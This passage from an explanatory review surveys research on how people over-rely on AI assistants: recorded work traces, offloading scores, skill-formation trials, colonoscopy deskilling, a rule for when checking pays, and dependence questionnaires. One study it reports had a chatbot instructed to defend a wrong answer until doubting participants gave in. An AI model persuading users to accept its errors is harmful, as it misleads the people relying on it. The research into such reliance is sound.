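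Much of what people ask assistants for is not a choice between answers. Ruth's summary might contain thirty statements, one of which is false. She could delete it, correct it, reword it without noticing the problem, or leave it in and add a caution, and it isn't obvious which of these count as following the AI. Researchers could score each statement separately, or they could have experts mark the finished work, as in the trials with doctors. Expert marking doesn't produce the same simple ratios, but it still allows a comparison between good and bad advice. Raees and Papangelis note that the existing measures come mostly from tasks with fixed answers and that researchers have hardly begun to adapt them to generated text.

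Expert marking still depends on the experts knowing what a good answer looks like. They would know this for the summary, but in the message to Ruth's friend about the loan, they could judge little beyond whether the wording was polite and clear.

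## Recording how people work with an assistant

Expert marking covers only the finished work, so it can't show whether Ruth checked her summary before she handed it in. To find out, someone has to record her while she works. This record, called a *process trace*, can also help locate the source of a mistake. If Ruth exchanged twenty messages with the assistant, the final text doesn't show whether the mistake came in with the third or the eighteenth.

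Asking people what they are thinking works badly, though it would be simpler than recording them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues tried it in pilot tests for *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. Participants stopped talking when nobody supervised them, and under supervision the talking added to the mental load of the task. Participants asked afterwards to explain what they had done often just described their actions again. Recordings avoid these problems, although people who know they are being recorded may take more care than usual.

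### From a recording to a score

A browser extension or screen recorder can capture most of what a person does at a computer, but nearly every event has more than one explanation.

| What researchers record | What it may indicate | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Asking for reasons, challenging an answer | Confusion about the task |
| Copying and pasting | Taking over the output whole | Moving text somewhere easier to check |
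| Edits after pasting | Correcting mistakes | Changing only the wording |
| Time with the output on screen | Careful reading | A phone call |
| Searches and other pages opened | Checking against another source | Looking for something unrelated |
| Tests run on code | Checking that it works | The assistant ran them unasked |

(Companies that study conversation logs from deployed assistants see the prompts but usually not what the user does in other windows.)

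The raw recording is a list of timed events, often thousands of them. Researchers merge trivial events, such as a string of small mouse movements, and divide the list into segments. They or a language model then decide what the person was doing in each segment and count how often each activity occurs. Pastes are easy to count, but to judge how many are too many, researchers need to compare the count with something outside the recording, such as the errors left in the finished work or an estimate of how the person would have worked alone.

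### Behaviour that went with over-reliance

Liu and colleagues compared recordings with errors. Their 77 participants, recruited from two universities, worked in a browser with the task on the left half of the screen and a GPT-4 chatbot and a search engine on the right. An extension logged clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, copying, pasting and pauses longer than three seconds.

All three tasks contained planted errors. In one, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival, once on the moon and once in a desert. They had the chatbot's help for only one of these rankings, and it defended a wrong ranking with plausible reasons. In another task, participants summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and the chatbot's version contained 11 altered facts. They also planned a trip to Copenhagen using suggestions that contained 20 checkable errors, such as wrong admission prices.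 They had 15 minutes each for the two rankings, the summary and the trip plan.

For the ranking task, the over-reliance score was how much worse a person did with the chatbot than without it. Unlike an ordinary count of accepted errors, this score includes a comparison with unaided work. For the other two tasks, the score was the share of planted errors that remained in the person's final text. This measure is cruder, because someone who writes a very short summary will leave out most of the errors without noticing any of them.

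The researchers then cut each recording into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds. A neural network condensed each window into 64 numbers, so that similar behaviour produced similar numbers, and a clustering program used those numbers to group the windows. The researchers labelled each window with that person's over-reliance score for the whole task. If the windows in a cluster came mostly from people with high scores, the behaviour those windows shared was a possible sign of over-reliance.

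On the trip task, high scorers copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time, and didn't edit the result. Low scorers pasted one to three times and sometimes changed the text afterwards. On the ranking task, some high scorers went back to the chatbot's list for every item, switching windows three or four times in ten seconds, while low scorers read the chatbot's answer and then ranked the items themselves. On the summary task, high scorers scrolled quickly and pasted one long block, whereas low scorers placed the cursor at particular words and changed them. On both the summary and trip tasks, low scorers also tended to spend time near the start just scrolling and pausing on the task page, presumably reading it.

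The remaining pattern suggests that counting challenges to the assistant may be a poor way to detect checking. Nine participants in the ranking task paused for a long time, then typed, deleted and retyped a question to the chatbot. Typical questions were why salt tablets would be useful, or "But there is no air on the moon?" These participants had high over-reliance scores. They had noticed that something was wrong, but they took their doubts to the chatbot that had made the mistake, which the researchers had told to defend its answer. One participant reported discussing the disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". Jones and colleagues' participants were also easier to persuade in conversation than with a one-line message. A check needs a source that doesn't share the error, and a recording can at least show whether the person opened one.

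These patterns separated users only weakly. The program found 154 clusters, and Liu and colleagues kept the 54 in which windows held back from the clustering had over-reliance scores similar to the rest. Only 18 of those 54 had scores significantly above or below average. That is more than the roughly three that chance would produce in 54 independent tests, but these tests were far from independent. Windows started one second apart, so neighbouring windows were almost identical, and the team analysed the same sessions again at each of six window lengths.

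Most of the patterns also appeared in only one task. Frequent pasting was a sign of over-reliance in trip planning, but it couldn't be one in the ranking task, where people only ticked boxes. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data for a predictive model, and they don't report how often the patterns would correctly identify an over-reliant person. They also list other explanations for the same behaviour, including the 15-minute limit, low motivation and inexperience. Their results suggest what to look for in larger studies, but they are not yet a reliable basis for employers to flag staff.

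### Counting the work handed over

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, measure how much of the work a person gives to an assistant, whether or not the assistant gets it right. They begin with a recording of screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Software cuts it into segments where the screen changes, and language models describe each segment and combine the segments into steps, each with its own small goal. A model then picks out the steps that involved an AI tool. For each of these, it writes the steps that an average person would have needed to reach the same goal without one. The score is the share of steps saved:

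offloading score = (steps without the tool − steps with it) ÷ steps without the tool

Suppose Ruth spends an afternoon on the client summary and takes 12 steps, 3 of them with the assistant. The model estimates that an average person would have needed 11 steps to do what those 3 achieved. Working alone would then have taken 9 + 11 = 20 steps, so her score is (20 − 12)/20, or 0.40. A score of 0 would mean the assistant saved her no steps, and a score near 1 would mean it did almost all the work.

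The model also labels what people asked for (planning, execution, feedback or coordination) and what they did with the output (reused it directly, adapted it, pushed back against it or rejected it). Two people with the same score can have very different labels.

The researchers tested the score by checking whether it rose under time pressure, since earlier studies had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time. Forty experienced freelance developers each built one of four small web applications, such as a timer that prompts people to take breaks. Half had one hour and half had four, and all could use any AI tools they liked.

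The average score was 0.451 for those with one hour and 0.308 for those with four. Padmakumar and colleagues put the increase at 43%, although these averages give 46%. If the time limit made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about twice in a hundred experiments (p = 0.018). The groups didn't differ significantly, at the usual 5% threshold, on the simpler measures, which were the number of exchanges with the tool, the share of time spent using it, the share of the final code that came from it, and people's own ratings of mental effort. The effort ratings were almost the same, at 3.63 and 3.56 on a seven-point scale.

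Usage counts may still be useful. The share of code from AI was 15% in the one-hour group and 5% in the four-hour group, a difference that narrowly missed the significance threshold (p = 0.072). With 20 people in each group, a slightly less noisy measure could easily have passed. The share of steps involving AI tools did differ significantly, at 16.4% in the one-hour group and 9.7% in the four-hour group (p = 0.03). That count comes from the same recordings but doesn't require a model to estimate how anyone would have worked alone. Those estimates may improve the measure, but their contribution looks modest in this experiment.

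The labels are perhaps more informative than the score. Developers with one hour reused the tool's output directly in 25.6% of labelled interactions, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours. Those with four hours more often rejected output (22.8% against 15.6%) and more often asked for help with planning. They had a similar number of AI-assisted steps, about 18 on average against 17, but did more of their own work around those steps.

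That last detail points to a weakness in the formula. If Ruth spent five more steps adjusting fonts and margins, her total would rise to 17 steps with the assistant and 25 without, and her score would fall to 0.32, although she would have handed over as much work as before. Five steps spent checking the figures would have the same effect. The formula also counts every step equally, whether it's renaming a file or working out why a client's costs have doubled, and leaves out thinking that isn't visible on the screen.

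The imagined steps describe an average person, so a developer who could never have built the drag-and-drop feature alone gets the same score as one who could have done it in ten minutes. Twenty participants judged some of the steps the model had written for their own work, rating over 60% as reasonable, 15% as unreasonable, and the rest in between. These ratings are decent support for using the score to compare groups, but a few bad estimates could change one person's score considerably.

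Because a high offloading score alone does not show over-reliance, Padmakumar and colleagues combine it with an outcome that people might care about, in this case how well the developers understood their own programs. After finishing, each developer answered ten questions about the code, such as how it stored past sessions. A language model graded the answers against the program, from 0 for incorrect to 1 for fully correct, and the researchers treated an average of 0.33 as good enough. Someone with a high offloading score and poor understanding may be relying on the tool in a way that will cause trouble when the program needs repair.

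Across all 40 developers, however, the score had almost no relation to understanding (a correlation of −0.145, which could easily be chance in a group this size). The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out 11 people who had moderate or high offloading scores and also understood their code well, but excluding people who don't fit a trend always makes it look stronger. Five of the 11 said they had used the tool for features they didn't know how to build, and one described discussing the plan with it at length. Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that this group was using the tool to learn, in which case heavy reliance may have been appropriate.

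That explanation is plausible, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the data. A further study would need to predict from the recordings which participants will understand their code, and then test them. Recalling a program just after finishing it also does not show that someone could write the next one. Researchers test that ability by taking the assistant away.

Under the combined measure, a score of 0.40 would be little cause for concern if Ruth could clearly explain why the client's costs went up. If she had the same score but no idea where the figure came from, she should probably go back to the accounts before signing.

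### Students in a real course

Both of these studies gave people tasks invented for research, but an earlier study, *Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025), recorded students in their own courses. The students were in a university programme where small groups, led by a fellow student, practise mathematics, physics, chemistry, economics and public health. For three weeks in autumn 2023, ChatGPT-4 replaced the human peers for the first half hour of each session. Of the 216 students assigned to the chatbot, 182 used it for at least one quiz problem, producing 315 conversations.

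RAIR and RSR require a first answer, which learners often don't have, so Zheng and colleagues asked four yes/no questions about each conversation: whether ChatGPT was correct, whether it addressed what the student had asked, whether the student followed it, and whether the student's final answer was right. Teaching assistants graded the final answers, and GPT-4o answered the other three questions. GPT-4o agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time, but the test had fewer than 30 cases.

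In 65 conversations (21%), the student followed correct, relevant advice and got the problem right, which the researchers call appropriate reliance. In 66, the student followed such advice but still got the problem wrong. In another 46, the student ignored such advice and got the problem wrong. The student followed wrong advice and got the problem wrong in only 13. The researchers take the fact that more students failed by ignoring good advice than by following wrong advice as a sign that students did not over-rely.

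The comparison doesn't account for how rarely ChatGPT was wrong. It gave correct and relevant advice in 212 conversations and wrong advice in 56. Students ignored good advice and failed in 46 of the 212 (22%), and they followed bad advice and failed in 13 of the 56 (23%). At these rates, the two faults were about equally common, and students had more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice.

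The same counts raise a question about the labels:

| ChatGPT's advice | Students who followed it | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 65 of 131 right (50%) | 35 of 81 right (43%) |
| Wrong | 17 of 30 right (57%) | 9 of 26 right (35%) |

The other 47 conversations contained correct statements that didn't address the student's question. Students who followed wrong advice did at least as well as those who followed correct advice. The numbers are small, and the problems may have differed in difficulty, but the labelling probably explains part of this result. In one conversation labelled as wrong, ChatGPT gave two answers to the same sum, −617.00 and −618.67, and the second was correct. A student who worked out which one to believe would appear to have followed wrong advice and succeeded by luck.

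The time records are hard to interpret too. Students spent an average of three minutes in conversation with the chatbot and another two between its last message and handing in an answer, with standard deviations of more than four and a half minutes for each. In those last two minutes, a student could have been redoing a calculation or chatting with a classmate.

The study's findings about student behaviour are dated, because ChatGPT was less than a year old when the study began and many of the students were unfamiliar with it. The method is less dated, because researchers can ask its four questions about any conversation on a problem with a known answer. They can also use the questions to distinguish failing to follow good advice from failing to apply it, which a simple measure of agreement can't do.

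### When is a check worth making?

All these studies treat checking as a good sign, but not every check is worth the effort. A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much checking is enough.

Suppose an assistant's answer is wrong with probability *p*, and an undetected error costs *L*. Someone who never checks can expect to lose *pL* per answer. A check costs *c* and catches an error with probability *d*. Someone who checks pays *c* every time and also loses *p*(1 − *d*)*L* on average from the errors that slip through. Subtracting one total from the other shows that checking pays when

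*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

A check is worthwhile only if the error rate times the chance of catching an error times the harm from the error exceeds the effort of checking.

Suppose a check takes Ruth 3 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and each error she misses takes her an hour to correct. If the assistant is wrong 10% of the time, each check saves her an average of 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 4.8 minutes of corrections, more than the 3 minutes it takes. If the assistant is wrong 2% of the time, each check saves only 0.96 minutes, so she would do better to skip it and occasionally spend an hour on corrections. She breaks even at an error rate of 6.25%.

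The formula applies to a single fact or a whole document. If her summary contains 30 statements and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is about a 26% chance of at least one error. If checking has an 80% chance of catching the problem and missing it would lose her an hour, she can justify spending up to about 12 minutes checking the whole summary. She should spend most of that time on the figures, where errors are serious and easy to confirm.

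The harm from some errors is harder to measure. A mistake about ibuprofen and hay fever tablets could hurt her, and the leaflet takes a minute to read, so she should check even if the assistant is nearly always right. The loss should also include harm to other people. If Ruth loses an hour to a wrong figure but her client loses a loan, a rule based on her time alone will lead her to check too little. The value of *d* depends on the kind of check, and was probably close to zero for the people who asked the chatbot about air on the moon.

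The rule also affects how to interpret the recordings. Developers with one hour had less time to check than those with four, so some of their extra reliance may have been sensible. Liu and colleagues' participants received $25 and a warning that they might get less if they didn't take the work seriously, but a wrong museum price in an imaginary trip to Copenhagen had no other consequence for them. Pasting the chatbot's suggestions without looking them up could have been a reasonable use of their 15 minutes. A trace can show whether someone checked and for how long, but researchers need other sources for the error rate and how serious an error would be.

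Error rates differ a great deal between assistants. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, now consists of 3,000 open questions that models answer without search or other tools (Artificial Analysis, *Intelligence Benchmarking*). One of its results is a "hallucination rate", which *AA-Omniscience* (2025) defines as the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

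*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that the rate in October was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its successor Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong, because the questions it got right are not part of the calculation. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly. It guessed wrongly on 11% of the remaining 42%, which is about 4.6% of all questions, and declined to answer the rest. A user who receives an answer wants to know how often such answers are wrong, and for Carbon that is 4.6 out of every 62.6, or 7.4%. Argon got 48% right, and the same calculation gives 4.2%. A model with Carbon's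 accuracy and a hallucination rate of 59% would be wrong in 30% of the answers it gave. (GPT-6.2 Astra is more accurate than Carbon, so its true figure should be somewhat lower.)

Suppose Ruth put these questions to each model, with the same catch rate and the same hour at stake, and took 3 minutes to check each answer. A check would save her 2.0 minutes with Argon, 3.5 with Carbon and 14.4 with the model that guesses most. She should check answers from the last two but not from Argon, where a check takes longer than the time it saves. A researcher who expected the same amount of checking from all users would call her careless with Argon or wasteful with the other two.

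Her own questions are probably easier than the benchmark's, and an assistant that can search the web or open her client's accounts will make different mistakes, so she can't copy these error rates directly into the formula. She could estimate her own by checking every answer for a week or two and counting the errors, which makes early checks worth more than the formula implies. She would need to repeat this when the model changes. If she had learned that she could skip the check with Argon, that habit would be slightly too lax with Carbon, even though Carbon has more knowledge.

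## Testing people without the assistant

The most direct way to find out what people can do alone is to test them without the assistant. In a typical experiment, one group works or practises with an assistant while a comparison group does the same work without one. Both groups then take the same test unaided.

Suppose Ruth's firm takes on 40 trainees and gives half of them, chosen at random, an assistant for three months. Before the trial, both groups average 50 out of 100 on a summary written alone. After it, they write another summary alone, and the group with the assistant averages 60 while the other group averages 70. Both groups improve, but the trainees with the assistant learn half as much. If the firm had tested only those trainees, it would have seen their marks rise by 10 and concluded that the assistant was a good teacher.

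Records of use can't measure how well people work without an assistant, because they cover only what people do with help. Padmakumar and colleagues' offloading score, for instance, was almost unrelated to how well developers understood their own code. The quality of assisted work is a poor guide too. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask an AI for help. Predictions based on the assisted period overestimated how well people who had asked for help would later do alone.

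The comparison group matters as much as the unaided test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students score much higher on assignments where AI is available than in supervised exams without it. But exams also differ from assignments in format, stakes and timing, so the gap doesn't show how AI affected the students' learning.

### Programmers learning a new tool

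*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial run through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. The 52 participants were programmers who had never used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, including writing a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution on request. All participants then took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they found faults in code, worked out what code did and explained the ideas behind the library.

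Anthropic gives the average quiz scores as 50% with the assistant and 67% without it. (The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) If the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred experiments. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time. The score gap was widest on the questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the typical programmer without the assistant ran into three errors during the tasks and had to resolve them, while the typical programmer with it ran into one.

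They also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the assistant's users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or verify code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
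| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the bottom three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people who had no assistant. Asking for explanations may protect learning, but the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn. Testing this would require assigning people at random to different ways of using the assistant.

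The table also suggests that a usage log could easily mislead someone trying to judge how much people learned. People who kept asking the assistant to fix or verify their code sent 5 to 15 messages and would look conscientious in a log, yet they learned least. People who had the assistant write the code and then asked questions about it started the same way as those who had it do everything. People who retyped the assistant's code by hand did no better on the quiz than people who pasted it.

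Unaided tests are hard to enforce because some participants cheat. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after stricter warnings. They then changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings to make sure the comparison group wasn't using AI. Researchers who can't see participants' screens should be less confident that their unaided group followed the rules.

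The trial lasted about an hour, and the programmers were paid a flat fee and told to finish as fast as they could, using a library they didn't need for their jobs, so skipping the lesson was fairly sensible. They also took the quiz straight afterwards, so it couldn't show what they would retain. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) tested 55 computing students twice. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote better code than those with web search alone (89% against 69%) but remembered less about the tasks, both immediately (41% against 53%) and 48 hours later (39% against 52%). The gap hardly changed, so the ChatGPT group seem to have taken in less at the start, and there was no sign that they forgot faster.

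### School mathematics

Whether an assistant harms learning may depend on its design. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues compared two designs in a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised on set problems, and then they sat an exam on very similar problems without books or laptops.

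Some classes practised with their textbook and notes. Others had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but came with the correct solutions, a list of common mistakes and instructions to give hints and withhold answers. Compared with the textbook classes, practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base classes scored 17% lower. An earlier version of the paper, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results behind these percentages, shown here as marks out of 100:

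| Practised with | Practice | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The 17% is therefore a loss of 5.4 marks, with a margin of error that runs from about 1 to 10 marks. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores, and its users then did about as well alone as pupils who had used a textbook. GPT Base users didn't realize they had learned less, and GPT Tutor users wrongly thought they had done significantly better on the exam.

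When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time. It could have harmed pupils by teaching them mistakes or by doing the work for them. Bastani and colleagues favour the second explanation, because pupils did not do much worse on exam problems whose practice versions GPT Base tended to get wrong. Their estimates imply that pupils would still lose about 3.5 of the lost marks with an assistant that made no mistakes. But that 3.5-mark loss is within the margin of error on its own, so the trial leaves some doubt about what a more accurate model would do.

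*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) removes some of that doubt, because the researchers gave the assistant (GPT-5) the correct solutions. In the first experiment, 354 people recruited online worked through 12 fraction problems, about half of them with the assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. On three more problems, those who had used it got 57% right and the others 74%. However, the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12, and the assistant could help weak participants reach three. In a second experiment with 667 people, they screened everyone with an unaided pretest, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%), which was still unlikely to be due to chance. People who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65% right, and those who had asked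 for hints got 76%, although here too people chose how to use the assistant.

The participants with the assistant had missed some practice and may also have been less willing to try, but they wouldn't have forgotten how to subtract fractions in a quarter of an hour. In the first experiment they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group. In the second, the difference was small enough to be chance (10% against 7%). Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, so an unaided score reflects effort as well as ability. Researchers could separate the two by paying for correct answers, or by testing people again a few days later without offering the assistant in between.

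Other results suggest that practising with an AI tutor can improve later performance. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, randomly assigned more than 6,000 American middle-school pupils to use a mathematics practice platform with or without an AI tutor designed to avoid giving direct answers. Some pupils also had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, so copying one answer was not enough to advance. In a test a week later, pupils under this rule who had the tutor scored about three percentage points higher on the first exercise they had practised than those who did not. The gain was only marginally significant, but it was about as large as the benefit of having practised that topic at all.

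*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of programming students and found a small average benefit that could easily be zero. Results differed significantly depending on whether students could use AI in the exam. Three of the ten studies allowed it, so their exams measured how well students work with an assistant rather than what they can do without one.

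### Doctors who already had the skill

The programmers and pupils failed to learn something new. The best-known evidence on whether people lose skills they have had for years comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI used in colonoscopy is a detector that marks suspicious spots on the screen, so the comparison with chat assistants is only an analogy.

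*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) used the records of four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector in late 2021. After that, 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, worked with the detector on some days and without it on others. In the three months before its introduction, these doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

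The fall of six points is large, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the patients before and after were different people, and they were not randomly assigned to the two periods. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and their total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The largest falls came at the centres that had started with the highest rates, but we would also expect this if those rates had been high partly by luck.

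A further reason for doubt is that doctors using the detector found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. The doctors may have become less careful both with and without the detector, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per patient stayed the same.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found only this study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI. A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with an AI detector. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before they had the detector,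 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, and the difference between the first and last was negligible after adjustment.

This is reassuring, but the margin of error for the experienced doctors still allows a fall to about 23%. The less experienced ones also had, on average, 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work was measured, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so the effect may wear off once the detector is gone. (Yuichi Mori is an author of both papers.)

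### Testing judgement as well as skill

The Polish doctors had surely not forgotten what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had become less motivated and less focused when deciding without AI. If so, they still had the skill but were exercising less independent judgement. A person can also lose a skill but keep their judgement. The shopkeeper who can no longer write to his suppliers in French may still know that a letter shouldn't apologise for a late payment.

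One way to test judgement is to record a person's view before and after they consult the assistant. Ruth might write two sentences about the unpaid loan, talk to the assistant, and then write two more. The question has no correct answer, so changing her mind wouldn't be a mistake, and talking to her sister might have changed it too. A more informative test would involve many people, with the assistant arguing the friend's side to half of them and the user's side to the rest. If most people end up on whichever side the assistant took, they are contributing little judgement of their own. Some participants should not write down a view beforehand, to show whether doing so affected the result.

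Another way is to close the conversation and ask people for their reasons. Bergh and Vassar's recall questions come fairly close to this. Their students who had ChatGPT's help also credited themselves with only 45% of the code they submitted, compared with 81% in the other group. But people forget their reasons for sound decisions, and they can recite an assistant's reasons without having weighed them. It is better to change the case and ask, for example, whether Ruth would send the same message if her friend had just lost her job. Someone who adopted only the assistant's conclusion will probably struggle to answer.

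Researchers can also plant errors in people's own finished work. In the decision experiments, the errors were in the assistant's advice, which tests whether people accept what they are told. Researchers could instead alter Ruth's summary after she has finished it and ask her to look it over before she signs, which tests whether she knows what her own document says. Suppose it contains 30 figures and the researchers change 5. If Ruth queries 4 of those 5 and also 5 of the 25 they left alone, she catches 80% of the errors with a false alarm rate of 20%. Both rates matter because someone who queried every figure would catch every error without knowing anything. The researchers would need a comparison group who had written their summaries without the assistant, and would have to restore the figures before a client saw them. The nearest existing evidence is the fault-finding part of Shen and Tamkin's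 quiz, though the faulty code was not the participants' own.

### When losing a skill is a harm

A low unaided score is not necessarily a problem, since people can lose skills such as long division without missing them. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which let accountants stop doing raw calculations and spend their time on better tax strategies. Bastani and colleagues, by contrast, cite the American aviation regulator, which advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly when it failed. These examples conflict less than they appear to, because they involve different skills. For any particular skill, it helps to ask whether people need it to supervise the assistant, whether they could lose access to the assistant, and whether they mind losing the skill.

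The need for supervision can be roughly calculated. In the earlier example, the assistant was wrong 10% of the time, Ruth lost an hour to each undetected error, and a three-minute check caught 80% of errors. Checks and missed errors together took an average of 4.2 minutes per answer. Suppose her skills fade until the same check catches only 30% of errors. She would then lose 7.2 minutes per answer if she checked and only 6 if she didn't, so she would do better to stop. She would lose 1.8 minutes more per answer than she did with her full skill, and nobody would check the figures any more. At an error rate of 2%, checking took more time than it saved even with her full skill, so the skill would have no value for this purpose.

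People rarely need the whole skill to supervise an assistant's work. Shen and Tamkin expect remembering the exact syntax of code to matter less as AI improves, but think people will still need to read code, find faults and understand the underlying ideas. Similarly, a calculator is almost never wrong, but its user may press the wrong key, so being able to estimate the answer roughly is more useful than being fast at long division. The programmers' largest gap was in finding faults, which is worrying because supervisors still need that ability.

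People can lose access to the AI because of an outage, a cancelled subscription or, at the Polish centres, a schedule that turned it off on certain days. How much this matters depends on how urgent the task is and how quickly the skill returns. Ruth can finish the summary the next day if the firm's system goes down for an afternoon, but a pilot has to fly the plane immediately. If the Norwegian trial's finding of no lasting loss is correct, experienced doctors may need only a short period of unaided practice before they work without a detector.

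Whether losing a skill matters is partly up to the person who loses it, and researchers needn't worry about someone who is happy to forget long division. But people can't mind a loss they haven't noticed, and the Turkish pupils with GPT Base did not realise that they had learned less. It would be fairer to show people their unaided results before asking whether they mind. Even then, their answer doesn't settle the matter when the loss can harm other people, as with the nurse who stopped working out drug doses.

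## Questionnaires about reliance and dependence

Asking people about their reliance is cheaper than recording them at work or testing them without the assistant. It can also cover things that those methods miss, such as whether people feel uneasy making a decision alone, or whether they talk to the assistant because they are lonely. Researchers usually ask with a *scale*, a set of statements that people rate from, for example, "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They then add up or average the ratings, so misreading one statement has less effect on the result.

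### How researchers build a scale

Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), for example, followed the usual steps to develop the scale of 12 statements, or *items*, in *LLM-D12* (LLM stands for large language model). They first wrote 26 items about personal relevance, emotional bonds, productivity and decision-making. In spring 2025, 526 British adults rated each item from 1 to 6. All of them used a language model almost daily or said they depended on one significantly. The researchers soon dropped seven items because people who scored high on the rest of the scale did not reliably score high on these.

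Next, Yankouskaya and colleagues looked for groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together, a method called *exploratory factor analysis*. If people who call the model their "go-to" for decisions also tend to feel uneasy deciding without it, a shared property, called a *factor*, may explain both answers. An item's *loading* shows how closely its ratings follow the factor, with 0 meaning not at all and 1 meaning perfectly. They ran this analysis on half of their participants and removed more items that loaded weakly or overlapped too much with others. This left two groups of six items each, which they named *instrumental dependency* (with items such as "Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy") and *relationship dependency* (with items such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion").

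The grouping might be a fluke of those 263 people's answers, so researchers test it on other people. In a *confirmatory factor analysis*, they fix the groups in advance and check how well the groups predict the correlations between items in the new data. For two items in the same group, the predicted correlation is the product of their loadings. The go-to item has a loading of 0.78 and the uneasiness item 0.75, so they should correlate at about 0.59. For items in different groups, researchers also multiply by the correlation between the two factors, which was about 0.71, so the go-to item and an item about feeling less alone (loading 0.94) should correlate at about 0.52.

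The *comparative fit index*, a common measure of how well such predictions fit, compares the model with one in which all the items are unrelated. A perfect fit gives 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90. LLM-D12 reached 0.96 in the other half of the sample. Yankouskaya and colleagues had already used everyone's answers to screen the items, so that half was not completely new. The result supports sorting the items into two groups, but it doesn't show that either group measures dependence.

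*Internal consistency* is the degree to which the items in a group agree with each other. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, it is roughly

α = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

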